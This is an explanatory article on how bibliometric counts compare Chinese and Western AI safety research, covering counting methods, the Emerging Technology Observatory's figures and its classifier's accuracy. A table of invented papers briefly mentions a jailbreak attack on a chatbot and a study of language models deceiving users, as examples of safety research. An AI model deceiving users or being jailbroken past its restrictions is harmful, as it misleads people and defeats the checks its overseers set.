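# How published counts compare Chinese and Western AI safety research output

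## What these counts measure and how a count becomes a national share

A bibliometric count uses the number of publications as a proxy for research activity. Several organisations have counted papers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, and some have reported how many come from China and how many from the United States or Europe. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), produced the largest count. Stanford University and Concordia AI have produced others. *AI Policy in China*, by Concordia AI staff member Ng, describes Concordia AI as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance.

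These counts include only published papers, so they exclude research that companies keep private, and they give a trivial paper the same weight as an important one. In its documentation, ETO describes research output as a "single, incomplete indicator" and warns users not to rely on it alone to decide which countries are ahead.

Turning papers into a national figure takes four steps: choosing a set of papers, deciding which are about safety, crediting those to countries, and converting the credits into a number. Reasonable people could choose differently at each step.

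### Choosing the papers

ETO's count starts from the English-language AI articles in a large merged database of scholarly literature, as *How we define AI safety* explains. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), starts from papers accepted at six AI conferences. Both exclude articles in Chinese-language journals. The conference count also misses a good deal of Western safety work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 study of three of the same conferences, lists workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts among the work missing from conference proceedings, and suggests that these make up a large part of the field.

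### Deciding what is about safety

AI safety research has no agreed boundary. ETO found no authoritative journal and no standard category for it in the main research repositories, so its staff wrote a definition, labelled articles by hand, and built a classifier (a program that sorts papers automatically) to imitate their judgement. They ask users to treat the numbers as estimates.

The term "AI safety research" has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, which ETO uses, it is work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness (whether a system copes with unfamiliar or hostile inputs), explainability, bias, and alignment with human intentions. The much narrower sense, frontier AI safety research, covers the risks and control of the most capable general models and of specialised systems in dangerous areas such as bioengineering.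 Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) uses the narrow sense, and its chart of the scope includes the language models GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 but excludes the older GPT-3 and the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

A paper on racial bias in a small credit-scoring model is safety research in the broad sense, but a count of frontier AI safety research would exclude it. Concordia AI acknowledges that its rule leaves out many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. It chose the rule because it wanted a clearly defined set of papers that it could be confident in.

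Other counters draw other lines. Stanford HAI counts "responsible AI", which it finds by keyword and divides into privacy and data governance, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. This overlaps heavily with ETO's broad sense but isn't the same, since ETO leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a language model read each title and abstract and put frontier safety in one class, reliability and explainability in another, and ethics and fairness in a third. ETO's definition would gather much of all three into one total. (That study has no breakdown by country, so it can say something about definitions and nothing about China.)

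A count can also cover only part of the field. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) covers only robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods by which a system learns what its objective should be). CSET, which published the study, notes that these three areas are not exhaustive.

The usual Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全 (*réngōng zhìnéng ānquán*), is ambiguous because its last word, *ānquán*, means both "safety" and "security". English speakers in the field tend to separate the two. Concordia AI describes safety as protecting against the harm AI systems could cause, through accidents or misuse, and security as stopping people from attacking or compromising the systems themselves. Where a Chinese text leaves the meaning open, Concordia AI translates the term as "AI safety/security". Ding's newsletter of translations, *ChinAI*,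 does the same in issue #343 with the title of a government think tank's report. A Chinese institute that announces a number of *ānquán* papers may therefore be including work on data protection or network defence that an American counter would leave out. Some topics, such as tricking a model with hostile inputs, belong under both headings in any language.

### Crediting papers to countries

Counters assign a paper to a country by author affiliation, the organisation an author lists on it, and not by nationality. A Chinese citizen working at Stanford therefore adds to the American figure. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns in the column headings of its *AI safety* table that some articles lack information about "author nationality", but it uses the phrase loosely, since the columns count authors' organisations.

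International companies make it harder to assign research to a country. Concordia AI lists Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory, among the key Chinese safety groups. It leaves ByteDance Research, which belongs to the Chinese company behind TikTok, off its map of groups because researchers based in the United States did the relevant work. Both decisions are based on where the researchers work, and classifying each company by its home country would reverse them.

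When a paper has authors in several countries, full counting gives each country a whole credit, while fractional counting splits a single credit among them. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) gives the example of a paper from four countries, each of which gets 1 credit under full counting and 0.25 under the simplest kind of fractional counting. ETO uses full counting.

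Fractional counting can split a paper's credit equally among countries, organisations, addresses or authors. In Waltman and van Eck's example of a paper with five authors in three countries, the second country gets 0.33 of a credit if countries share equally, 0.40 if addresses do, 0.50 if authors do, and nothing if all the credit goes to the first author's country. They lean towards splitting by author or by address. When nine of ten authors work at one organisation and the tenth at another, splitting the credit equally between the organisations probably misstates who did the work. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) cites several studies that document many more methods.

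Specialists mostly criticize full counting because national counts add up to more than the number of papers in the world, a problem explained in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015). The same review notes that papers with authors in several countries attract more citations on average, so full counting also raises a country's citation scores. Waltman and van Eck recommend fractional counting for comparisons that correct for different citation habits between fields, but their argument doesn't directly apply to a simple count of papers in one field.

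For a plain tally, the choice between full and fractional counting depends on the question. Full counting shows how many papers a country contributed to, while fractional counting comes closer to measuring how much of the work happened there. Full counting is a sound method, but its results are easy to misread as shares of the work.

### Ten invented papers

Suppose someone counting papers has finished the first two steps and has ten safety papers, all invented for this example. Each paper with authors from more than one country has four authors, and the table lists the first author's country first.

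| Paper | Where the authors work |
|---|---|
| 1 | United States |
| 2 | United States |
| 3 | United States (2 authors), Britain (2) |
| 4 | United States (1), China (3) |
| 5 | China (3), United States (1) |
| 6 | Britain (1), China (3) |
| 7 | China (3), Britain (1) |
| 8 | China |
| 9 | Unknown |
| 10 | Unknown |

Papers 9 and 10 list no organisation that the database could match to a country, which is common in real data. The next table credits the other eight papers in four ways. Its last column gives the China-to-US ratio, which is the number of papers credited to China divided by the number credited to the United States in the same count. A ratio above 1 means China is ahead.

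| Method | United States | China | Britain | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Fractional, split by country | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Fractional, split by author | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.33 |
| First author only | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

Depending on the counting method, the two countries are level, the United States leads, or China leads by a third, and none of these results is a mistake. China leads when each paper's credit is divided among its authors, because most of the researchers on the cross-border papers work in China. Dividing the credit by country hides that majority, and counting only first authors hides it further.

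A country's global share is the number of papers credited to it divided by all papers in the set, including those with no known country. Under full counting, China's share here is 5 out of 10, or 50%, the American share is also 50%, and the British share is 30%. These add up to 130%, even though two papers are credited to no country. A 50% share for China therefore doesn't leave 50% for everyone else, and a pie chart would misrepresent such shares.

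The unknown papers instead lower each country's share, because they enlarge the total without adding to any country's credits. If the counter drops them, China's share rises to 5 out of 8, or 62.5%, but the ratio stays at 1.00 because it doesn't use the total. The ratio is therefore safer to use across counts, but only if the unknown papers resemble the rest. If both unknown papers came from Chinese universities, the true ratio would be 7 to 5, or 1.40. If both were American, it would be 5 to 7, or 0.71.

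Safety intensity is the share of a country's own AI papers that are about safety. Calculating it requires the country's total number of AI papers, which the ten safety papers don't provide. If American organisations published 50 AI papers of every kind in the same period and Chinese organisations published 125, American safety intensity is 5 out of 50, or 10%, and Chinese intensity is 5 out of 125, or 4%. The countries have the same safety output, but safety's share of American AI papers is two and a half times as large. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* used a figure of this kind, from ETO's data, for American authors. Intensity gives some indication of a country's research priorities but is a poor guide to volume, since a country with a small AI field can have a high intensity and very few safety papers.

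The definition of safety can change the result more than any of this. If the definition is limited to work on frontier models and only papers 1, 2 and 4 qualify, full counting gives the United States three and China one, a China-to-US ratio of 0.33. If papers 4, 7 and 8 qualify instead, the ratio is 3.00. A reader can't tell from the broad count of ten which ratio to expect.

### What "Western" means

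None of the sources gives a single Western total, and the comparison is nearly always with the United States. ETO's table lists countries individually, with rows for Germany, Britain and France but none for Europe. Stanford HAI also lists countries but discusses Europe as a group alongside China and the United States.

Under full counting, a correct Western total has to be worked out from the list of papers, because adding up the country rows counts a paper more than once if it has authors in several Western countries. In the invented set, the United States has five credits and Britain has three, which makes eight, but only seven papers have an author in either country because paper 3 is credited to both. This double counting happens more often as more European countries are added.

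The comparison also depends on which countries are grouped together. In the example, China and the United States each have a count of 5, but the United States and Britain together have 7.

Sources also differ on whether "China" includes Hong Kong. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, while Concordia AI includes work led by a University of Hong Kong professor in its survey of Chinese research.

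### The counts and their editions

Most of the counts recur, and each edition covers its own span of years. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has published two written summaries, first *The state of global AI safety research* and then *Still a drop in the bucket*, and its online table is more recent than either. For the conference count, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) precedes the 2026 edition by one year. Concordia AI announced a new report on Chinese safety research in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, in July 2026, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives monthly figures from that report. Toner and Acharya's study of three subfields is not part of any of these series.

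| Who made it | Years covered | What is counted | Western comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Observatory, first summary | 2017–2022 | Safety articles, broad sense | Yes, by country |
| Emerging Technology Observatory, second summary | 2018–2023 | Safety articles, broad sense | Yes, by country |
| Emerging Technology Observatory, online table | 2019–2024 | English-language safety articles, broad sense | Yes, by country |
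| Concordia AI, 2024 report | April 2023 – May 2024 | Frontier safety papers and preprints with substantial Chinese authorship | No |
| Concordia AI, 2026 report, as given by EconoTimes | Monthly figures for June 2025 and April 2026 | Chinese frontier safety papers | No |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | 2019–2024 | Responsible-AI papers at leading AI conferences | Yes, by country |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | 2019–2025 | Responsible-AI papers at six AI conferences | Yes, by country, with Europe also discussed as a group |

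## Reading the largest count: the Emerging Technology Observatory's current figures

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes its count through the Research Almanac, an online dashboard with a page for each of more than 20 research topics. As of late 2026, the AI safety page covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. ETO lists these ten countries as having the most articles under full counting.

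| Country | Articles | Global share | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 13.0 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 39.8 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 50.9 |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 32.0 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 25.5 |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 26.9 |

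China has 57% as many articles as the United States and ranks second, with more than two and a half times as many as Germany. Germany has only 261 more articles than India, which ranks fifth.

The shares of 21% and 12% add up to 33%, but the United States and China very likely produce more than a third of the world's safety papers. Much of the remaining 67% is probably papers that ETO couldn't assign to any country.

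### Why the shares look low

ETO's country table doesn't give a total, but dividing a country's article count by its percentage share gives an estimate. If 11,829 articles are 21% of the set, the set has about 56,300 articles. The same calculation for China gives about 56,400. The percentages are rounded, but all ten are consistent only with a total between about 55,000 and 57,500, so 56,000 is a reasonable estimate.

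The ten countries have 31,796 credits in total. An article with authors in more than one of them counts for more than one credit, so fewer than 31,796 articles have a known author in any of the ten. The remaining articles, more than about 24,000 or 43% of the set, have none.

Some of those articles come from countries below the top ten, such as South Korea and Singapore. But none of those countries can have more articles than Japan's 931, so filling the gap would take about 26 countries publishing as much as Japan. That isn't plausible, so a large part of the gap must be articles with no known country.

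Databases of this kind often lack country information. ETO draws on several sources, including the preprint server arXiv, where much AI research first appears. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) notes that arXiv's metadata records neither affiliations nor countries. The study therefore used the text of the papers, starting with email addresses, to assign countries to 92% of its sample. ETO also draws on OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly records. *OpenAlex* (2025) cites a finding that more than 60% of the database's records lack some or all institutional information.

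ETO has tried to fix this with a new system for identifying authors' organisations. According to its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, the system added more than 3.5 million country affiliations across the whole database. Some publication counts fell because the system also corrected wrong affiliations. ETO's *Documentation* for the database reports that 28% of distinct organisations still have no country. The share of articles without a country is a different figure, because a large university appears on thousands of papers and an obscure institute on one or two.

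The gap looks larger in safety than in other topics. On the Emerging Technology Observatory's pages, the credits of the ten largest countries equal about 70% of all articles for AI as a whole, about 75% for AI in medicine, and 57% for safety. A larger share of articles from countries outside the top ten could explain some of the difference, but preprints are a likelier cause. The next lowest figure, about 63%, is for large language models, another topic whose papers often appear first as preprints.

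If, for illustration, 15,000 of the 56,000 safety articles had no known country, dropping them would raise the American share from 21% to 29% and the Chinese share from 12% to between 16% and 17%. The published shares are therefore best read as minimums. A Chinese organisation appears on at least 12% of the articles that ETO classes as safety research, and the true figure is probably several points higher.

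### China and the United States side by side

China has 36% of the two countries' combined credits (6,772 of 18,601), a figure that does not depend on the uncertain total. This share is equivalent to the ratio of 0.57, but some readers find it easier to picture.

The 36% figure is better for comparing Chinese output with American output. Anyone who concludes from the 12% global share that China is a marginal producer has been misled mostly by missing data. The global share is still the right figure for claims about research worldwide, as long as it is given as "at least 12%".

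The 36% is a share of credits, not papers, and enough articles have both American and Chinese authors for the difference to matter. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses ETO's data to show that China overtook Britain in 2017 as American safety researchers' most frequent foreign partner and has remained so, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. If the two countries shared 1,000 papers (an invented number), the 18,601 credits would come from 17,601 papers. About 62% of those papers would have American but no Chinese authors, 33% would have Chinese but no American authors, and 6% would have both.

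The comparison also assumes that articles with no known country resemble the others. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications in top-tier journals* (Lovakov and Sterligov, 2026) gives some support for this assumption. It checks OpenAlex against Scopus, a commercial database, for 200 German institutions. Lovakov and Sterligov selected journals for which the two databases held nearly the same number of publications, so that any difference would come from the affiliations. OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers, yet the two databases ranked the institutions in almost the same order. Lovakov and Sterligov conclude that OpenAlex is good enough for comparisons but needs better affiliation data before anyone relies on its absolute counts.

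Comparing institutions within one country is easier than comparing China with the United States, though. *Beyond openness* (2025) looked at articles from Chinese journals in OpenAlex and found that only 68% had any affiliation text and only 44% had a link to an identified institution. The 68% matters more here because ETO identifies organisations itself from the raw text. The figure can't be applied directly to the safety page, because ETO's count leaves out much of what those journals publish. But it does suggest that if missing data biases the comparison, it does so by undercounting China.

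China trails the United States by 5,057 articles. If 15,000 articles have no known country and all of them come from one of these two countries, about 10,000 would have to be Chinese and 5,000 American for the totals to be equal. That is two Chinese articles for every American one, while the ratio among articles with known countries is about four Chinese to seven American. Counting the missing articles could narrow the American lead a good deal, but is unlikely to erase it.

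### The most-cited papers

ETO also ranks countries by their number of top-cited articles, meaning the most-cited 10% from each publication year. The United States has 1,643 of these (30%) and China has 916 (16%). These shares imply a total of about 5,560 top-cited articles, which is consistent with a tenth of 56,000. The last column below shows the share of each country's own safety articles that are top-cited.

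| Country | All articles | Top-cited papers | Part that is top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1,186 | 230 | 19.4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 209 | 14.1% |
| United States | 11,829 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 13.5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 313 | 12.7% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 264 | 10.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 100 | 4.3% |

Both leading countries have a larger share of the top-cited papers than of all articles. More complete country records probably explain part of the difference, so it may not reflect quality alone. The ten largest countries' credits equal 73% of the top-cited papers, against 57% of all articles, so a smaller share of the top-cited papers seems to have no country recorded.

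The China-to-US ratio is nearly the same among top-cited papers (0.56) as among all articles (0.57), so a Chinese safety article is about as likely as an American one to be among the most cited of its year.

That seems to conflict with the average citation counts, which are 48.1 for American articles and 35.5 for Chinese ones. One reason is that Chinese output grew much faster over the period, so more of China's articles are recent and have had less time to collect citations. The plain average combines all six years, while ETO picks the top-cited articles year by year, so a 2024 article is compared only with other 2024 articles.

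The other reason is that American articles in the top-cited set average 235.3 citations, while Chinese ones average 171.8. ETO's averages imply that this top tenth accounts for about three-quarters of the citation gap between the two countries. The remaining articles average roughly 18 citations for the United States and 14 for China. So the United States has more of the very highly cited papers, but ordinary papers from the two countries do about equally well, especially after adjusting for age.

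Full counting may slightly overstate the American position. *A discussion of measuring the top-1 percent most-highly cited publications* (2022) reports that, in science generally, splitting credit for joint papers lowers the American figure more than the Chinese one. ETO gives only whole credits, so we can't tell from its page whether the same is true of safety research.

### Universities and companies

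The next table combines ETO's two lists of leading organisations, one for all articles and one for top-cited papers. A dash means the organisation isn't in that list's top ten.

| Organisation | Country | All articles | Top-cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | United States | 646 | 126 |
| Tsinghua University | China | 588 | 145 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | 494 | 83 |
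| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | United States | 452 | 86 |
| Stanford University | United States | 445 | 93 |
| University of California, Berkeley | United States | 412 | 87 |
| Google | United States | 363 | 119 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | United States | 358 | – |
| Technical University of Munich | Germany | 340 | – |
| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 86 |
| Nanyang Technological University | Singapore | – | 75 |
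| University of Washington | United States | – | 73 |

Tsinghua, in Beijing, ranks second to Carnegie Mellon on the full list and first on the top-cited list. About a quarter of its safety articles are top-cited, compared with a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's and a third of Google's. This counts against the view that Chinese safety research is high in volume but low in influence. However, Tsinghua has fewer papers with very high citation counts, and its top-cited papers average 162.9 citations, the lowest of any organisation on that list, compared with 540 for Google's.

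Only two Chinese organisations appear on either list. They account for at most 16% of China's safety credits, so a reader who looks only at the leading names will miss most of the Chinese work.

Among companies, Google (363 articles) and Microsoft (326) lead, followed by IBM (241) and Amazon (194). Tencent, in fifth place with 162, is the highest-ranked Chinese company, followed by Alibaba (125) and Meta (124). Robert Bosch, Nvidia and Baidu complete the top ten. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together have 363 credits, the same number as Google.

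OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from ETO's list of ten companies, although they build some of the most capable models and do a great deal of safety work. Semafor remarked on OpenAI's absence from the leading contributors in 2024. The list reflects who publishes papers more than who works on safety.

The Emerging Technology Observatory also doesn't merge subsidiaries into their parent companies. Its page for autonomy research, for example, lists DeepMind separately from Google and places it in the United Kingdom. Anyone who wants a total for Google therefore has to find and add up its separate entries, some of which count towards Britain.

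### Why the rows don't add up to a Western total

The Western rows (the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, France and Italy) add up to 21,766 credits, equal to 39% of the set. Joint papers between these countries are counted more than once, so the number of separate articles to compare with China's is lower by an unknown amount.

Europe makes this worse, because adding up the totals of many small countries that often collaborate abroad will count many papers more than once. Waltman and van Eck compared whole and split credits for 25 countries across all of science and found that some, such as Switzerland and Scotland, lose far more than others when credit is split, because they collaborate abroad so much.

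In its written summaries, the Emerging Technology Observatory credited American organisations with 30% of safety articles from 2018 to 2023 and European ones with 18%. The combined share could be anywhere from 30%, if every European article also had an American author, to 48%, if none did. It is surely closer to 48%, but the published percentages aren't enough to calculate it.

A partial remedy exists. ETO publishes a separate dataset of joint papers for each pair of countries, with AI safety as one of its topics. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for that dataset explains that a paper from three countries counts once for each of the three pairs. For two countries the correction is exact:

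separate articles = credits of A + credits of B − joint papers of A and B

This subtraction doesn't work for papers from three countries. A paper from the United States, Britain and Germany adds three credits, and subtracting its three pairs removes all three, so the paper isn't counted at all. The result is too low and the plain sum is too high, so the two roughly bracket the true total. The bracket is imperfect because ETO leaves out any pair with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year. An exact total requires the list of individual articles, which licensing restrictions keep private.

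Even with the full list, anyone comparing the two would still have to decide how to count papers with both American and Chinese authors, which belong to both the West and China. A fair comparison would put these papers in a separate category, as in the invented example of 1,000 shared papers above.

### How much of each country's AI research is about safety

The figures so far depend partly on how much AI research a country does of any kind. Safety intensity removes that effect.

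The best-known figures for safety's share of AI papers cover 2017 to 2021. In April 2024, Semafor published ETO's finding that 5% of 172,621 American AI papers from those years were about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese AI papers. ETO's current pages allow a new calculation for 2019–2024.

| Country | AI articles | AI safety articles | Safety intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% |
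| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9% |
| Canada | 44,181 | 1,486 | 3.4% |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2% |
| France | 40,424 | 1,159 | 2.9% |
| Italy | 42,216 | 1,047 | 2.5% |
| Japan | 57,389 | 931 | 1.6% |
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% |
| India | 186,797 | 2,327 | 1.2% |

American intensity is about three times China's, with current values of 4.52% and 1.47%. These round to 5% and 1%, the same as the older Semafor figures, so the older figures don't establish a fivefold difference. Rounding percentages this small can greatly change their ratio, and the Semafor figures support only "several times".

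China's intensity is low, but India's is lower and Japan's is about the same, so explanations based on something peculiar to Chinese politics or culture need more support. The United States has an unusually high intensity. To match the American figure with its present volume of AI research, China would need about 20,800 safety articles, roughly three times what it has.

Safety makes up a larger share of AI articles at the leading Chinese organisations than in China as a whole. The share is 4.1% at Tsinghua, close to the American average, and 1.9% at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Among Chinese companies, it is 4.8% at Tencent, 4.2% at Baidu and 3.4% at Alibaba. American companies have higher shares still, with 7.9% at Google and 7.0% at Microsoft. Some of the difference from the national average is a selection effect, because these organisations are listed for publishing a lot on safety.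 Still, China's average is low mainly because of the hundreds of thousands of AI papers from everyone else, many of which apply AI to a practical problem where safety may never come up.

### Whether China really is less present in safety

ETO has drawn the same conclusion in both of its written summaries. In the first, it found that Chinese authors were less prevalent relative to the United States in safety than in AI overall or its other subfields. In the second, it softened this to "may be less prevalent". ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which used 2017–2022 data, also found that Chinese researchers focused more on robotics and especially on computer vision, while the United States was slightly ahead in language processing and further ahead in safety.

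The current Almanac has enough topics for a proper test. The last column of this table shows China's share of the credits held by the top ten countries in each topic, which reduces the effect of articles without an assigned country.

| Topic, 2019–2024 | China's global share | US global share | China-to-US ratio | Ratio, top-cited papers | China's part of ten-country credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
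| Large language models | 29% | 15% | 1.88 | 1.10 | 45% |
| AI as a whole | 25% | 14% | 1.76 | 1.38 | 36% |
| Adversarial machine learning | 27% | 18% | 1.48 | 1.27 | 35% |
| AI and cybersecurity | 19% | 17% | 1.10 | 1.01 | 26% |
| Autonomy | 19% | 18% | 1.09 | 0.99 | 28% |
| AI in medicine | 15% | 21% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 20% |
| AI safety | 12% | 21% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 21% |

Safety has the lowest Chinese share and the lowest China-to-US ratio of the seven, so the finding holds on current data. China has 1.76 articles for every American one in AI as a whole, but only 0.57 in safety. The ratio is lower in safety because the American share rises from 14% of all AI articles to 21% of safety articles, while China's falls from 25% to 12%.

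The result is less clear when safety is compared with medicine. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* presents China's 15% share of articles on AI in medicine as a possible surprise beside 21% for the United States. China's global share is three points lower in safety than in medicine, but its share of the ten-country credits is slightly higher. Much of this is due to India, which has 15% of articles in medicine and only 4% in safety, so it takes up more of the ten-country total in medicine. ETO's conclusion still holds because it compares China with the United States, but the looser claim that China has less of a presence in safety than in every other topic does not.

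Any global share has a similar problem on its own. The Emerging Technology Observatory's page for AI in cyber defence gives China 15%, the same share as in medicine, but in cyber defence China is ahead of the United States and behind India, which has 23%.

When only top-cited papers count, China's ratio to the United States barely changes in safety but falls in the other six topics, including from 1.88 to 1.10 in large language models. ETO's summaries don't discuss this difference. China publishes relatively little on safety, but compared with American work, its safety papers reach the most-cited tenth more often than its papers on other AI topics do.

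China's low safety count is hardest to reconcile with its output in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models and defences against them. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) gives China 8,984 articles on this topic and the United States 6,064, and nine of the ten most productive organisations are Chinese. ETO's own definition of safety includes robustness to hostile inputs, so one would expect the two sets of articles to overlap heavily. Yet China has only 6,772 safety articles in total, so at least 2,212 of its adversarial machine learning articles, about a quarter, must be missing from the safety count. Counting all adversarial machine learning articles as safety research would raise China's safety total by at least 2,212, or about a third, and might well raise the American total too.

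## Checking how the Observatory selects papers and credits countries

ETO credits an article to a country only after the article passes several filters, any of which could have removed the missing Chinese work on adversarial machine learning. Every filter makes mistakes, but the mistakes distort the comparison between China and the United States only if they affect one country more than the other.

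### Building the list of AI articles

The Emerging Technology Observatory keeps its records in the Merged Academic Corpus, a database of over 280 million scholarly articles from five sources: arXiv, OpenAlex, the commercial database The Lens, the open dataset Semantic Scholar, and Papers with Code, a free platform for machine-learning papers.

Many papers appear more than once, for example as a preprint and again as a conference paper, so ETO's software looks for duplicates. It treats two records as the same article if they share at least two of four features: title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). It also matches records that share one of these features and either the year or the authors' surnames, and records from the same year with nearly identical text. The software is less accurate when records contain few details, or when a paper's details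 are in Chinese in one database and in English in another. Leftover Chinese duplicates don't inflate the safety count, though, because ETO drops every article that has neither an English title nor an English abstract.

A classifier then picks out the articles about AI. CSET's researchers built it from a language model for scientific text and trained it on arXiv papers, which carry subject tags from their authors and arXiv's editors. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) tested it on arXiv papers held out of its training. Of the papers it selected, 89% were about AI (its precision), and it selected 87% of all the papers about AI (its recall).

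The classifier did worse on papers from 13 leading AI conferences, labelling only 73% of them as AI research. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) reported 81% for a larger set of conference papers. The papers the classifier missed included one on releasing data privately and one on correcting selection bias in statistics.

ETO runs its safety classifier only on articles that the AI classifier has already selected, so it can't find safety papers that the AI classifier missed. The safety classifier's recall is 79.8%. If the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, about 69% of the safety papers in the database pass both (0.87 × 0.798). Using the conference figure of 73% for the AI classifier instead of 87% lowers this to 58%.

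Mistakes at this stage may affect some countries more than others. Schoeberl and colleagues compared four ways of finding AI papers in an earlier version of the database, which still had a large Chinese-language source. The American share was 13% or 14% whichever method they used, while the Chinese share ranged from 35% to 44%. The Chinese range would probably be narrower in today's English-only count, but this result is a good reason not to assume that a method treats both countries alike.

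### What the definition takes in

Under ETO's full definition, safety research has to aim directly at making AI systems do their job in real-world conditions with "minimal adverse side effects". The idea is that a system can do well in the laboratory but fail in use because the data differ from its training data or someone feeds it malicious inputs.

Besides robustness, explainability, bias and alignment, the definition normally includes monitoring and controlling AI systems, reward specification (giving a system the right goal when that goal is hard to state), testing systems in the settings where people use them, and practical measures such as training users.

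ETO normally excludes most privacy research, along with theoretical arguments about what fairness or ethics means, research agendas, and studies of AI research itself. It also excludes research that uses AI to solve a safety problem in another field, such as detecting intruders on a computer network. Public policy papers are less likely to qualify, even when they discuss AI safety, because they usually deal with incentives for developers rather than how to build or deploy a safe system.

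Four invented papers show how this works.

| Paper | Does it count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak attack (a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its restrictions) | Yes | Robustness includes malicious inputs |
| An audit of a hiring model for racial bias | Yes | Unwanted bias is on ETO's list |
| An experiment on whether language models deceive their users | Yes | It concerns alignment with human intentions |
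| A faster optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) | No | It improves AI in general, and any benefit to safety is indirect |

The optimiser is close to an example that ETO gives itself, a new variant of gradient descent, the standard training method.

The way authors present a paper can affect whether ETO counts it. An essay on what racial fairness requires of a hiring model probably wouldn't count, and neither would a research agenda for studying deception. The jailbreak paper is less likely to count if it mainly promotes a higher benchmark score. ETO's rule is to leave out articles whose subject or argument is unclear.

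The rule about benchmarks may explain some of the missing Chinese articles on adversarial machine learning, where a paper's main result is often that a new attack succeeds more often than older ones. Another likely reason is that the two pages use different methods. For most academic subjects, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a deliberately generous standard, assigning each article to its three best-matching subjects. ETO doesn't describe a separate classifier for adversarial machine learning, so that topic's page probably uses the generous standard. The missing articles are therefore only weak evidence that the safety classifier overlooks Chinese work.

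### Building and testing the safety classifier

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety research or not. They chose articles that might be relevant, including papers from safety-related conferences and workshops, so safety papers make up a far larger share of the set than of AI research in general.

To get more training material, ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and wrote 83 rules for guessing whether an article is about safety. Of these, 69 are based on particular words, patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, place of publication or year. The other 14 are based on which group of similarly worded articles it belongs to. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%. Software then combined the guesses into a provisional label for each article, and ETO used those labels to train the final classifier, which estimates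 the probability that an article is about safety using logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

ETO tested the classifier on hand-labelled articles it had set aside. Precision was 73.1% and recall was 79.8%, so about 27 of every 100 articles the classifier selected didn't belong, and it missed about 20 of every 100 that did. That is slightly worse overall than CSET's classifiers for neighbouring topics. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reports 80% precision and 75% recall for cybersecurity, and 88% and 100% for large language models.

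The test was small. ETO set aside 15% of its data for it, which would include about 420 hand-labelled articles if those were spread evenly. ETO's published scores suggest that about 31% of these, or roughly 130, were about safety. With so few articles, both percentages have a margin of error of about seven points either way. Even fewer would have come from Chinese organisations, too few to give a useful accuracy figure for China.

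The labels are also open to dispute. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. If 31% of those articles were about safety, two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree 57% of the time, so 75% is only moderately good. The classifier agreed with ETO's labels more often, about 85% of the time by the published scores, although on different articles. It seems to have learned one team's judgement fairly well, but another team of experts would have produced a noticeably different count.

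The classifier may also be out of date. ETO published its definition in June 2023, and its log of major changes lists no update to the safety classifier since then, although the count extends to 2024. Schoeberl and colleagues warn that lists of search terms become outdated as a field's vocabulary changes, and most of ETO's rules depend on words and patterns. If the classifier misses newer papers more often, it would undercount China more than the United States, because a larger share of China's safety articles is recent.

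### Assigning a country

For each organisation that an author lists, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) first looks for an entry in the Research Organization Registry, a public list of research institutions, and uses the country given there. If the organisation has no entry, ETO uses its own model to try to identify the country, and leaves the field empty if that fails.

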